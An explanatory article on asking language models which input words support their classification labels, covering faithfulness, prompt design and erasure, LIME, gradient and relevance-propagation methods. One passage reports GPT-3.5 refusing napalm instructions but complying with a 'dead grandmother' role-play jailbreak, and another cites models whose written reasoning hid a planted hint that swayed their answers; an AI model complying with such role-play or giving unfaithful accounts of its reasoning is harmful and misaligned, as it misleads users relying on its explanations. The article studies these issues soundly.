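# Attribution-style explanations in text classification: asking a model which input words support its prediction

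## What an attribution-style explanation is

An attribution-style explanation is a list of words from a text that a language model identifies as supporting the label it has just given that text. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) gives an example. A user asks for the sentiment of "I hate waking up early." and the model answers "Negative". The user then asks for the most important word for determining the sentiment, and the model answers "hate".

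A user can get such a list by asking one more question in plain English, without access to the model's inner workings. But any reader of English would also have chosen "hate" without consulting the model. The answer may reflect how the model arrived at "Negative", or it may only reflect how people usually talk about sentences like this one. The two probably match for a sentence this short, but they can differ for a longer text, and then a user who acts on the list can be badly wrong about the classifier.

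### How one model gives both the label and the explanation

A text classifier takes in a text and returns one label from a fixed set: positive or negative for a film review, say, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Developers normally fit it to examples that people have already labelled, adjusting its parameters until its labels match theirs as closely as possible. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, describe one of the simplest kinds. It turns a text into a vector $x$ that counts how often each word of the vocabulary occurs, and then computes

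$$f(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\langle x,\theta\rangle}}$$

where $\theta$ holds one learned coefficient per word and a result near 1 means "positive". Nobody has to ask such a classifier for its important words. A word with a large positive coefficient pushes every text that contains it towards the positive label, and anyone can read the coefficients off.

A large language model has no such table. It continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and billions of parameters contribute to each step. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests and good responses to them, after which it tends to continue a request with an answer. An instruction-tuned model can therefore classify a text by writing the label, then answer a question about that label. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) describes how chat software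 joins all the earlier messages into one long text, marking who wrote each one, and the model continues that text. When the model is asked for the important word, its input therefore includes both the sentence about waking up early and the label "Negative". It could produce "hate" just by matching a word to the label, whatever had led to the label.

A self-explanation is an explanation of a prediction written by the same model that made the prediction. This is fairly new. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) note in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that explanations used to come from a separate model or algorithm. Such algorithms are still in use, and the word scores they produce, called computed attributions here, are often used to evaluate the lists of words that models give. Madsen and colleagues see a possible advantage in self-explanation because the same weights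 produce both the label and the explanation, so the model could in principle draw on its own classifying behaviour, or simulate it, when it explains. They concede that earlier work found language models poor at this kind of self-modelling, but suggest that it may not be necessary, because a model that imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains would give matching answers anyway.

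Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They think genuine introspection is unlikely because the model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no extra information about how the prediction came about. This argument does not settle much by itself. An accurate explanation is possible because the same weights produce both the prediction and the explanation, but whether a given model gives one has to be measured.

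### Three styles on one sentence

Doi and colleagues study three styles of self-explanation taken from Madsen and colleagues. With a limit of one word, these styles produce the following for the example sentence:

| Style | What the model outputs | Output for "I hate waking up early." |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Input words that support the label | hate |
| Redaction | The input with the important words blanked out | I [REDACTED] waking up early. |
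| Counterfactual | The input, edited so that the label should change | I love waking up early. |

Of the three styles, only attribution lists the words that support the prediction. Redactions and counterfactuals are edited versions of the input, so the reader finds the words that mattered by seeing what a redaction removed or by comparing a counterfactual with the original. A counterfactual can also add a word, such as "love", that was not in the input.

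A model is more likely to make format errors in the edited texts, because it has to copy everything else unchanged. Doi and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model about 5,000 short social-media posts, before any extra training, and discarded the explanations that broke the format or the one-word limit. They kept 4,618 of the word lists, but only 1,291 of the redactions and 1,072 of the counterfactuals.

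All three outputs in the table imply that "hate" was responsible for the model's label. However, a model's answers in different styles often agree only in part, which is less than one would hope. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares attribution and counterfactual self-explanations on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Agreement was higher for Claude-4.6, a recent commercial model, but in most configurations it fell when explanations were compared token by token.

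The word "important" is also ambiguous, because a word can support a label without being necessary for it. In "I hate and detest waking up early", both verbs support "Negative", and either would probably be enough. Madsen and colleagues define the list by necessity, meaning that the model should be unable to make its prediction without the listed words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any explanation of a model can be judged on plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and on faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two standards strictly separate.

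A word list can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a classifier has learned from a film site where one critic, Dana Marsh, praises nearly everything. A new review reads "Excellent photography, but a long two hours. Dana Marsh." The model labels it "Positive" and, when a user asks for the most important word, lists "excellent". This answer is plausible because the word is in the text and is praise, which fits the label. But the label stays "Positive" when "excellent" is blanked out and changes to "Negative" when the name is, so the classifier relied on the name and its list was unfaithful. Most readers would have thought the faithful answer, "Marsh", was a mistake, but the developer could have used it to see what to fix.

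Classifiers can learn to rely on names in this way from ordinary training data. Wang and Culotta fitted the word-count classifier described above to 10,662 sentences from film reviews. The words with large coefficients included the director's name "spielberg", which was positive, and the actor's name "seagal", which was negative and weighted more heavily than "failure". Their classifier was far simpler than a language model, so the result doesn't show how often language models do the same. Accuracy figures may not reveal the problem, because the name keeps predicting the label as long as the test reviews resemble the training reviews.

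Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also warn against calling explanations faithful because they help people do better at a task. A system could highlight random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when its prediction is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had used.

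Their other main proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it misdescribes the model. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input than whether it is perfectly faithful.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the distinction to language models and argue that training favours plausibility. The models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they produce the sort of explanation a person would write. Many are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs according to human ratings. Raters can tell whether an explanation is coherent but cannot see the computation behind it. The argument is persuasive, but Agarwal and colleagues offer it as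 a hypothesis and do not test it. They illustrate the danger with an imagined model that predicts epilepsy risk. Its explanation lists blood counts and serotonin levels, and a physician accepts the prediction, but the model actually relies on the weekday of the appointment.

Agarwal and colleagues also give a real exchange in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, refused to explain how to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. The model then complied with a longer request that contained the word "napalm" inside a role-play about a dead grandmother. They infer that the model had not based its refusal on the word. That inference is too strong, because the word may well have mattered in the first request and been outweighed by the surrounding story in the second. A better test would have been to change only that word in the first request.

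*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether seeing a model's self-explanations helps other models predict its behavior. The explanations helped for every model studied, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. They were written in ordinary prose, so the finding does not carry over directly to lists of words, but it is a reason not to dismiss self-explanations in general.

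### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has a correct list to compare with the one an ordinary language model gives, because the model's computation is too large for people to trace by hand. Asking people to judge the list does not help, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Using human-written explanations as training targets does not help either, since the people who write them know no more about the model than the judges do.

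An attribution-style explanation has to address the label the model predicted, even when that label is wrong. If a model labels a gloomy review "Positive", a faithful explanation has to identify the words that led to the error. An evaluation that rewards good reasons for the correct label would instead favour explanations that cite the words the model should have used.

Researchers can get around the problem by training a model whose important word they know in advance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a procedure for this. The experimenters insert a special token into some of the training texts and let it determine the label. They train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, then check that both do about equally well on the original test set and that the first model follows the token in texts that contain it. A method for finding important words should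 rank the token at the top for those texts. The procedure provides known answers only for the specially trained model and a shortcut the experimenters chose.

With other models, researchers have to rely on the model's behaviour. In the usual method, the self-consistency check, they edit the input as the explanation implies and have the model classify it again in a new session. For training, Doi and colleagues construct substitute explanations from computed word importance, and say that fully faithful ones are unavailable.

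### From human rationales to prompted lists

People marked the words behind a label before models did. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to get more out of each labelled example. One of them went through 1,800 film reviews and highlighted the words and phrases that showed why someone should see or avoid the film, about eight or nine passages per review. Words that a human annotator marks as the reason for a label are called human rationales. With the largest training set, adding these rationales raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

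Even people do not agree closely on which words support a classification. Zaidan and colleagues paid two students to annotate a smaller set of reviews. The more thorough student's rationales overlapped with 69.6% of the other's, but only 42.3% of the more thorough student's rationales overlapped with any of the other's. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that measuring plausibility by comparing a model's explanation with a single person's can penalise a different but reasonable choice of words.

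In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gathered seven datasets with human rationales so that anyone could score a model's chosen passages against them. They noted that agreement with people measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on those passages.

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, then trained a single model to write a label followed by an explanation, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". For film reviews, the training explanations were passages that people had marked, so the model learned to reproduce human choices. They measured how much the model's explanations overlapped with those passages and asked human raters whether each explanation supported the label. A model could do well on both measures without having used the passage it gave as an explanation to predict the label.

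By 2023 the special training was no longer necessary. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a user asked ChatGPT only whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive or negative, and the model also cited "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth". The first two phrases are praise, but the third is a place name, and nothing in the answer shows whether it affected the label. Huang and colleagues then systematically requested lists of important words for 100 sentences from film reviews, in what they believed to be the first rigorous study of such explanations from a large language model.

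## Asking a model for the words

When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to label 100 sentences from film reviews, it labelled 92 correctly. When they also asked which words were important, it labelled between 80 and 88 correctly, depending on how they worded the request. Asking for an explanation may therefore affect the label as well as the list of words, so anyone writing such a request needs to check both.

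### Label first or words first

Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT give its label and its explanation in a single reply, and they tried both orders. In each order, they asked for either a score for every word or a short list of the top words.

| What ChatGPT had to output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then label | 85% |
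| Label, then the top words | 83% |
| The top words, then label | 80% |

The drop in the label-first rows is odd because a language model writes from left to right, so scores that come after the label cannot have influenced it. Only the request for scores could have, since the longer instructions were already in the model's input when it wrote the label. The difference between 92% and 88% is only four sentences and may be chance, though the twelve-sentence gap between the top and bottom rows is less likely to be.

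Newer models may not lose accuracy in this way. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, ran GPT-4o and Llama3-70B on 100 reviews from each of three datasets. One of their prompts asked for only a label, and another asked for a label followed by the top words. Accuracy was the same with both prompts in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. With the prompt that also asked for words, it was two points higher in one of the remaining combinations and two points lower in the other. They always asked for the label first, so they did not test whether asking for the words first affects accuracy.

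A developer can avoid the problem by asking in two steps. Doi and colleagues first have the model classify the text, then send a second message asking for the important word. The classification request is the same whether or not anyone asks for an explanation afterwards, so the explanation cannot change the label.

As described earlier, a model that can see its label may just pick a word that fits it. Madsen and colleagues therefore ask for the words in a new session, where the model sees the paragraph but not the label it gave earlier. The model then has to work out the sentiment again, and if it reaches a different answer, its list supports that answer rather than the original label. Madsen and colleagues limit this risk by keeping only the paragraphs that the model classified correctly, but a developer who wants to know why a classifier went wrong can't exclude its errors.

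Having the model list the words before it writes the label doesn't guarantee that the label is based on those words. When the model writes the label, its input contains the whole review as well as the list, so it can still use the rest of the review. For example, the classifier described earlier that relies on the critic's name, Dana Marsh, could list "excellent" and then write "Positive" because of the name, just as it would have done without the list.

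Research on step-by-step reasoning also suggests that a model's explanation can leave out something that affected its answer. Doi and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers added a phrase such as "I think the answer is (A)" to a question. The phrase changed the models' answers, but the reasoning the models wrote before answering often did not reflect it, even though that reasoning was much longer than a list of words.

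Words written first can still influence the label, even if they don't determine it. Huang and colleagues suspect that accuracy was lower with the scores first because word scores cannot capture the reasoning that sentiment requires, so a prediction based on them suffers. The evidence for this is thin, since the gap between the two orders was only three sentences for both kinds of explanation. Their warning that a model with a different prompt is in effect a different model matters more in practice. A list produced before the label explains a classifier prompted to work in that order, so if the classifier in use outputs only labels, the list may describe a different classifier.

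For most purposes, the label should be requested first, in its own message, and the words in a second message. Many current models write out some reasoning before their visible reply, so even a label at the top of the reply comes after other text. With two messages, the model still classifies the input before it receives the request for words.

### A list, or a score for every word

In the fuller version of their request, Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to "analyze how important every single word and punctuation token in the review was" and to give each one a score between −1 and 1, to three decimal places. This looks more informative than a list, and it resembles the output of algorithms that compute word importance from outside the model.

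ChatGPT's scores were much less fine-grained than they looked, because many words in a sentence shared the same score. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 distinct scores per sentence when it gave the scores before the label (roughly seven words per score) and 5.69 when it gave the label first (roughly three). Picking the top three words therefore often requires breaking a tie at random, as Huang and colleagues did.

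Huang and colleagues attribute the round scores to ChatGPT imitating people, who might rate a word at 0.5 or 0.75 but never at 0.6423. To get finer scores, they added worked examples to the prompt with invented values, such as 0.825 for "great" and 0.033 for "the". The scores became less round, but ChatGPT still used few distinct values and copied some from the examples. In a new review, it gave "great" 0.825 and gave 0.033 to "the" and most of the other minor words. Huang and colleagues dropped the examples. Madsen and colleagues avoid examples on principle, because a good one would have to contain a true explanation, which people cannot provide.

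The scale was also ambiguous. The scores were supposed to show importance for the classification, but the prompt defined −1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive sentiment. In a review that praised a film for its "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", ChatGPT scored "conflicted" at −0.5 when the scores came first and at 0.8 when the label came first. The lower score makes sense as a rating of the word's tone and the higher one as a rating of its importance, but it is unclear from the output which of them the model was giving.

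The words a model lists may not be the ones it scores highest. For a review that began "A film that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject", ChatGPT scored "rhythms" at 0.7, "inside" and "experience" at 0.6, and "watch" at 0.4. When asked for three words, it listed "rhythms", "experience" and "watch". This is a single case, but it is a reason not to treat a list as a shortened version of the scores.

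Researchers still ask for scores. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* uses a prompt that requires a prediction, a score for each attribute or token, and a counterfactual, all in one reply. The prompt defines each kind of explanation but deliberately does not specify how the model should derive it. Scores suit this task because a database record has only a handful of attributes. For ordinary text, a ranked list is easier to read and check, and Huang and colleagues did not find either form clearly more faithful.

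### How many words

A model may list most of the text if the prompt sets no limit. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested four open models on film-review sentences. In the first trials, the models returned about 80% of the tokens as reasons for the label, whereas people had marked about 30%. Such a long list is of little use to a reader, and it would do well on almost any test that blanks out the listed words, because hardly any text would be left.

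Brandl and Eberle then changed the request to "Return a maximum of x individual words from the text", and set x for each sentence to the number of tokens that people had marked. On one set of English sentences, the share fell to between 14% and 32%, depending on the model, compared with 29% for people. Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, exceeded the limit in about one third of cases, and Llama 3.1 exceeded it in 4%.

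An ordinary user can't set the limit this way because they have no human annotations to take it from. Other researchers set a limit by rule. Huang and colleagues asked for about one word in five. They print the limit for a sentence of $L$ words as $\min(1, \lfloor L/5 \rfloor)$, but this can never exceed 1 and their own example asks for three words, so they presumably meant $\max$. Tan and colleagues asked for one to three words from short reviews and for three or five from reviews that averaged 213 words.

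Asking for an exact number of words can also make the answer inaccurate. When asked for three, the model has to add two that did not matter if only one decided the label, or leave two out if five did. Doi and colleagues mostly ask for exactly one word, which makes answers easy to compare, and sometimes for "all and only the most important words", which leaves the number to the model. Asking for at most a set number of words is usually better for a user, because the model can list fewer.

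Brandl and Eberle also asked their models about signs of forced labour in long news articles. Here they set no limit on how much text the models could return and accepted whole passages, because the human annotators had marked phrases. For one of these signs, the abuse of vulnerable people, Llama 3.1 returned 23% of the text, while the annotators marked 5%. That is still a lot to read, although the excess was smaller than in the unrestricted trials on film reviews.

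### Saying what "important" means

Madsen and colleagues ask the model for the most important words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". Doi and colleagues use nearly the same clause in their sentiment prompt, but leave it out when they ask about news topics or about whether one sentence implies another. Brandl and Eberle ask for words that "show evidence for" the label. In their top-words prompt, Huang and colleagues ask for the "most significant words, ranked from the most positive sentiment to the least positive".

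These are different questions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two readings of an explanation that names a factor. The factor may be necessary, so that changing it would change the output, or sufficient, so that keeping it while removing the other information would preserve the output. The "without these words" clause is a request for necessary words, while "evidence" could mean either. Huang and colleagues requested a ranking by tone, so for a negative review the words that best support the label should come last. A program that took the first word as the most important would often pick the wrong word.

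The clause has the advantage of matching the self-consistency check. It would be unfair to ask a model for evidence and then mark its answer wrong because the words were not necessary for the prediction.

But the clause also depends on there being a short list of necessary words. The earlier sentence with both "hate" and "detest" has no single necessary word, but a user who combines the clause with a one-word limit is asking for one. In a long review full of praise, the smallest necessary set of words may be half the text. The model is likely to name something anyway, because the request allows no other answer. A user can add that option by allowing an empty list.

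It is unclear how much the clause changes what models list. Madsen and colleagues always kept it. They varied other parts of the wording, such as whether the request was about what "you" or "a human" could determine, and this had little effect on the one model they tested this way. Doi and colleagues dropped the clause only when they also changed the task. The clause probably does no harm, and it makes clear to a human reader what the list should contain.

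### The output format

When Madsen and colleagues gave models no format instructions, the replies included bullet points, numbered lists and comma-separated lists, often after an opening such as "Sure! Here are the most important words". They wrote simple rules to extract the words and then checked every extraction by hand, which is feasible in a study but not in a running system. Their prompts also include "Do not explain the answer", because explanations can't be tested in the same way as the word lists, but some models explain anyway.

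A stricter format makes the reply easier for a program to read. Doi and colleagues reused Madsen's prompts but asked for a single word after "Answer:" and for longer lists in JSON, a standard text format for data. Huang and colleagues had trouble getting consistent scores until they asked for them as a Python list. They worried that such unnatural output might make the explanations less faithful, so they also tried a plain comma-separated list. Neither format was clearly better, but the test was small.

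Older models often returned invalid JSON. Brandl and Eberle found syntax errors in 86% of replies from Llama 2, compared with 5% for Mistral and 2% for Llama 3.1. They used Llama 3.1 to repair the invalid replies. Such a repair could also change a word, so a program should compare the words before and after.

Some providers offer constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. The reply is then always valid JSON, but it can still contain the wrong words. *LEX-EC* (2026), a study of personality classification from text, avoided constrained decoding because it weakened the results in pilot tests. That evidence comes only from a footnote and concerns a different task, so it is worth comparing results with and without the constraint before ruling it out.

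Limiting the possible answers can help much more than tidying their format. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of asking for the three factors that most influenced a decision. Twelve let the model name the factors in its own words, and one required it to choose from a fixed list. The fixed list cut a measure of instability across repeated queries from 0.929 to 0.235 when models matched clients with financial advisors, and from 0.858 to 0.240 when models rated the risk in a prompt. Part of the gain may be superficial, since the same factor worded in two ways can be counted as two factors. Pawar and colleagues also stress that a stable answer may still be wrong.

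Their factors were fields such as age or financial goals, not words in a text. But the words in a text also form a fixed list, and a user can require the model to copy from it exactly.

### Turning the reply into a list of words

Even a well-formed reply may contain something other than words from the text, so Doi and colleagues also discard any list with a word that is not in the input. Before training, 4,204 of 5,000 one-word answers from their larger model on news headlines met all their rules. They count the rest as failures to follow instructions, not as unfaithful explanations. This is sensible because the self-consistency check requires blanking out the listed words, which is impossible if they aren't in the text.

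How strictly to reject answer words that are absent from the input is partly a matter of judgement. Madsen's models wrote "Awful" and "Worst" where the review had "awful" and "worst", and rejecting those answers would be pedantic. Accepting "hated" for "hate" is more doubtful, and "sarcasm", given for a sarcastic sentence, isn't a word in the text. Ignoring capital letters and surrounding punctuation is safe. Looser matching requires guessing which input word an answer refers to, and the guesses will tend to favour words that look reasonable to the programmer. Matching should also be by whole words, so that "art" does not match part of "party".

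A plain list of words does not distinguish between repeated uses of the same word. In "a good cast, but not a good film", the two uses of "good" point toward opposite labels. Huang's word-by-word format avoids this problem because it gives every occurrence its own entry, in the order of the text. A short list needs an occurrence number for each repeated word. Otherwise the program has to blank out either every "good" or an arbitrary one, and the results may differ.

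Models also tend to answer in phrases, sometimes with good reason, since a phrase like "not good" has a meaning that neither word has alone. A program can split phrases into words, though the list may then exceed its limit, or it can accept phrases and count the words in them. Either rule works if the developer chooses it before looking at the results and applies it to every model in a comparison.

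Finally, a model may refuse to answer. Madsen and colleagues discard replies such as "As an AI model I cannot do that." Huang and colleagues tried to prevent refusals by adding "Do your best given the sentence" because ChatGPT sometimes declined to judge sentences with words missing. Discarding refusals is reasonable, but it can make a model look better than it is if the model refuses mainly on difficult texts. Any result based on the remaining replies should therefore include the share that was discarded.

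### A complete prompt

The following request goes into the conversation after the model has classified a review in reply to an ordinary prompt. The program fills in the label and a small limit, such as 3 for a review of one or two sentences.

```text
You labelled the review above as {label}.

Which words in the review led you to that label? Choose words so that you would no longer give the review this label if someone blanked out all of them.

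- Name at most {limit} words, the most important first. Name fewer
  if fewer are enough.
- Copy each word exactly from the review. Give single words, not
  phrases.
- If a word appears more than once, state which appearance you mean,
  counting from 1.
- If no such short list exists, return an empty list.

Reply only with JSON in this form:
{"words": [{"word": "example", "appearance": 1}]}
```

This combines the choices above, but no study has tested this exact wording, so a developer should try it on a few dozen texts first. A program can then accept a reply if it passes these checks:

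1. The reply is valid JSON in the required form, once the program has removed any text around it.
2. The list has no more entries than the limit.
3. Every entry is a single word.
4. The word occurs in the review as a whole word, ignoring capital letters and surrounding punctuation, and it occurs at least as often as the appearance number requires.
5. No two entries point to the same place in the review.

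An empty list passes, but the program should count empty lists separately from refusals and from replies that fail a check. Some of the failures are also worth reading. For the review signed by Dana Marsh, "Marsh" passes every check, "Dana Marsh" fails the third, and "critic" fails the fourth, but either of these failed answers would have led the developer to the problem.

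## Computing word importance from outside the model

A developer who doubts the list for the Dana Marsh review can remove the name, run the classifier again and see whether the label changes. Erasure and LIME, two of the main ways to compute word importance, repeat this test systematically. Two others, gradient-based scores and layer-wise relevance propagation, use the arithmetic inside the model, and none of the four involves asking the model for its reasons.

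### Erasure

Erasure scores a word by how much the probability of the predicted label falls when the word is missing. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed it as a general way to study neural networks. Doi and colleagues use this version:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Here $x$ is the text, $\hat{y}$ is the label the model predicted for it, and $x_{-w}$ is the same text with "[REDACTED]" in place of the word $w$. The probabilities come from the language model, which assigns one to every possible next token at each step. A program can therefore read the probability of "Negative" at the point where the label should appear.

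The following table shows this calculation for "I hate waking up early." The probabilities are invented, and the only possible labels are "Positive" and "Negative".

| Word blanked out | Text the model receives | Probability of "Negative" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | I hate waking up early. | 0.96 | |
| I | [REDACTED] hate waking up early. | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| hate | I [REDACTED] waking up early. | 0.41 | 0.55 |
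| waking | I hate [REDACTED] up early. | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| up | I hate waking [REDACTED] early. | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| early | I hate waking up [REDACTED]. | 0.88 | 0.08 |

"Hate" has by far the largest influence. Removing it lowers the probability of "Negative" below one half, so the label changes. Removing the top-ranked word does not always change the label. If the probability had fallen only to 0.60, "hate" would still have ranked first, but the label would have stayed the same. The score for "up" is negative because the probability of "Negative" rose slightly without it.

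Li and colleagues measured the change for the correct label instead of the predicted one, and used a logarithmic scale. A negative score means that the word makes the model less likely to choose the correct label. One of the largest negative scores was for "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". These scores help developers find the causes of errors, but explaining the label the model actually gave requires measuring the change for the predicted label, as above.

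Erasure can miss important words when other words support the same label. Suppose the model gives "I hate and detest waking up early" a 0.98 probability of being negative, 0.94 with either verb blanked out, and 0.40 with both blanked out (these numbers are also invented). Each verb scores only 0.04, although together they decide the label. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, which would find the pair, but there are far more sets of words to try than single words.

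Another difficulty is that the model has to classify text that nobody would normally write. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) warn that the model may not have learned to handle such inputs. A drop in probability may therefore come partly from the strange marker. Deleting the word avoids the marker but can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the two methods can give different scores.

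Erasure needs the label's probability, which some commercial services do not provide. When Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT, they had to ask it to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. These numbers were too coarse for erasure. The erasure score was exactly 0 for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT wrote its word scores before the label, and for 54.5% when it wrote the label first. In one example, they removed words one after another from "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." The confidence stayed at 0.90 after they removed "ever", fell to 0.80 after "greatest", stayed there after "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure", and fell to 0.50 after "One".

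A text of $m$ words requires $m+1$ runs of the model, so 19 for an 18-word sentence and 1,001 for a 1,000-word article. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this prohibitive for modern models. That seems too strong for short texts. The runs are independent, so a program can do many at once, and each only has to produce a label. Doi and colleagues used erasure to build tens of thousands of training examples from short texts.

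### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For a text, it goes as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random set of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
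4. Fit a simple linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, using no more than a chosen number of words.
5. Take each word's coefficient in the formula as its score.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for it, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. The vector $z'$ has a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each that is missing, and $g$ is the linear formula. A positive coefficient means that the word tends to raise the probability of the label in texts similar to this one.

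LIME handles the sentence with "hate" and "detest" better than erasure does. Suppose it varies only the two verbs and weights the four resulting versions equally. Removing "hate" lowers the probability by 0.04 if "detest" is present and by 0.54 if it is not, so its coefficient is the average, 0.29, and "detest" gets the same. In practice, LIME gives less weight to the version missing both verbs because it is furthest from the original, which lowers both coefficients somewhat.

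Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts. For one post, however, the words LIME ranked highest included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to message headers and which a person would be unlikely to cite to justify the label. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

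LIME uses only the classifier's output, which can be a probability or just a yes or no for the label, so it works even with a service that returns only text. However, it has to run the classifier many times. The standard Python package uses 5,000 altered copies of the input by default, and with that many, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a fast classifier's prediction on a laptop in under three seconds. Huang and colleagues had to send every copy to ChatGPT. They cut the number to ten per token, an average of 183 per explanation, but each explanation still took about 20 minutes. At that rate, the default would have taken about nine hours. By contrast, ChatGPT gave its own word list in the same reply as the label.

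Changing the prompt in effect changes the model, so a fair comparison has to keep the prompt the same. Huang and colleagues therefore used the full explanation prompt for every altered sentence and discarded the explanations that came back, which accounts for some of those 20 minutes. A developer who requests the label in a separate message can use that short prompt for the altered copies, which makes each run much faster.

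LIME's linear formula adds up a separate effect for each word, but words often change each other's effects. "Good" supports a positive label on its own and a negative one after "not", so no single coefficient for "good" is right in both cases. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even for texts close to the original, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest checking how well the formula predicts the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. This is worth doing before reading the coefficients, because a ranking from a bad fit looks as orderly as one from a good fit.

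### Gradient-based scores

The first step in a language model is to turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A gradient measures how fast the label's score would change if those numbers changed very slightly. To compute it, a program runs the model forward to get the score and then works backward through the same calculation, as it would during training. Two common ways to turn the result into one number per token are

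$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

where $f$ is the label's score and $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$. The first, often called saliency, is the size of the gradient. It is never negative, so it cannot separate words that support the label from words that count against it. The second, Input×Gradient, multiplies the gradient by the vector itself and can have either sign.

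Fayyaz and colleagues computed both for three open models, starting from the label word the model produced. They could not do this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because computing a gradient requires the model's weights. With the weights, the method takes little compute, since one forward and one backward pass score every token, though the backward pass takes extra memory.

Input×Gradient is exact for the word-count classifier described at the start, because the classifier's score, before conversion to a probability, is a sum of word counts multiplied by coefficients. The gradient for a word is its coefficient, and multiplying it by the count gives the amount the score would lose if the word were removed. In a language model, the gradient changes from point to point, so it describes the effect of tiny changes to a word's vector and may poorly predict the effect of removing the whole word. For the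 sentence with two verbs of dislike, the probability of "Negative" is already close to 1, so its gradient can be small for both verbs even though the label depends on them. Using the label's score before conversion to a probability reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the layers below are not linear either.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. *Integrated gradients*, a well-known method, tries to fix this by averaging the gradient over a series of steps from an empty input to the real one. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that neither this nor another smoothing method worked well on large language models. They were promoting a rival method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

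### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the label's score among the words. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, adapted it to words in four steps:

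1. Turn each word into a vector.
2. Run the network forward to get the label's score.
3. Pass the score back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share that depends on how much it contributed.
4. Add up the shares that reach the numbers in each word's vector.

For an ordinary layer, the share of unit $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

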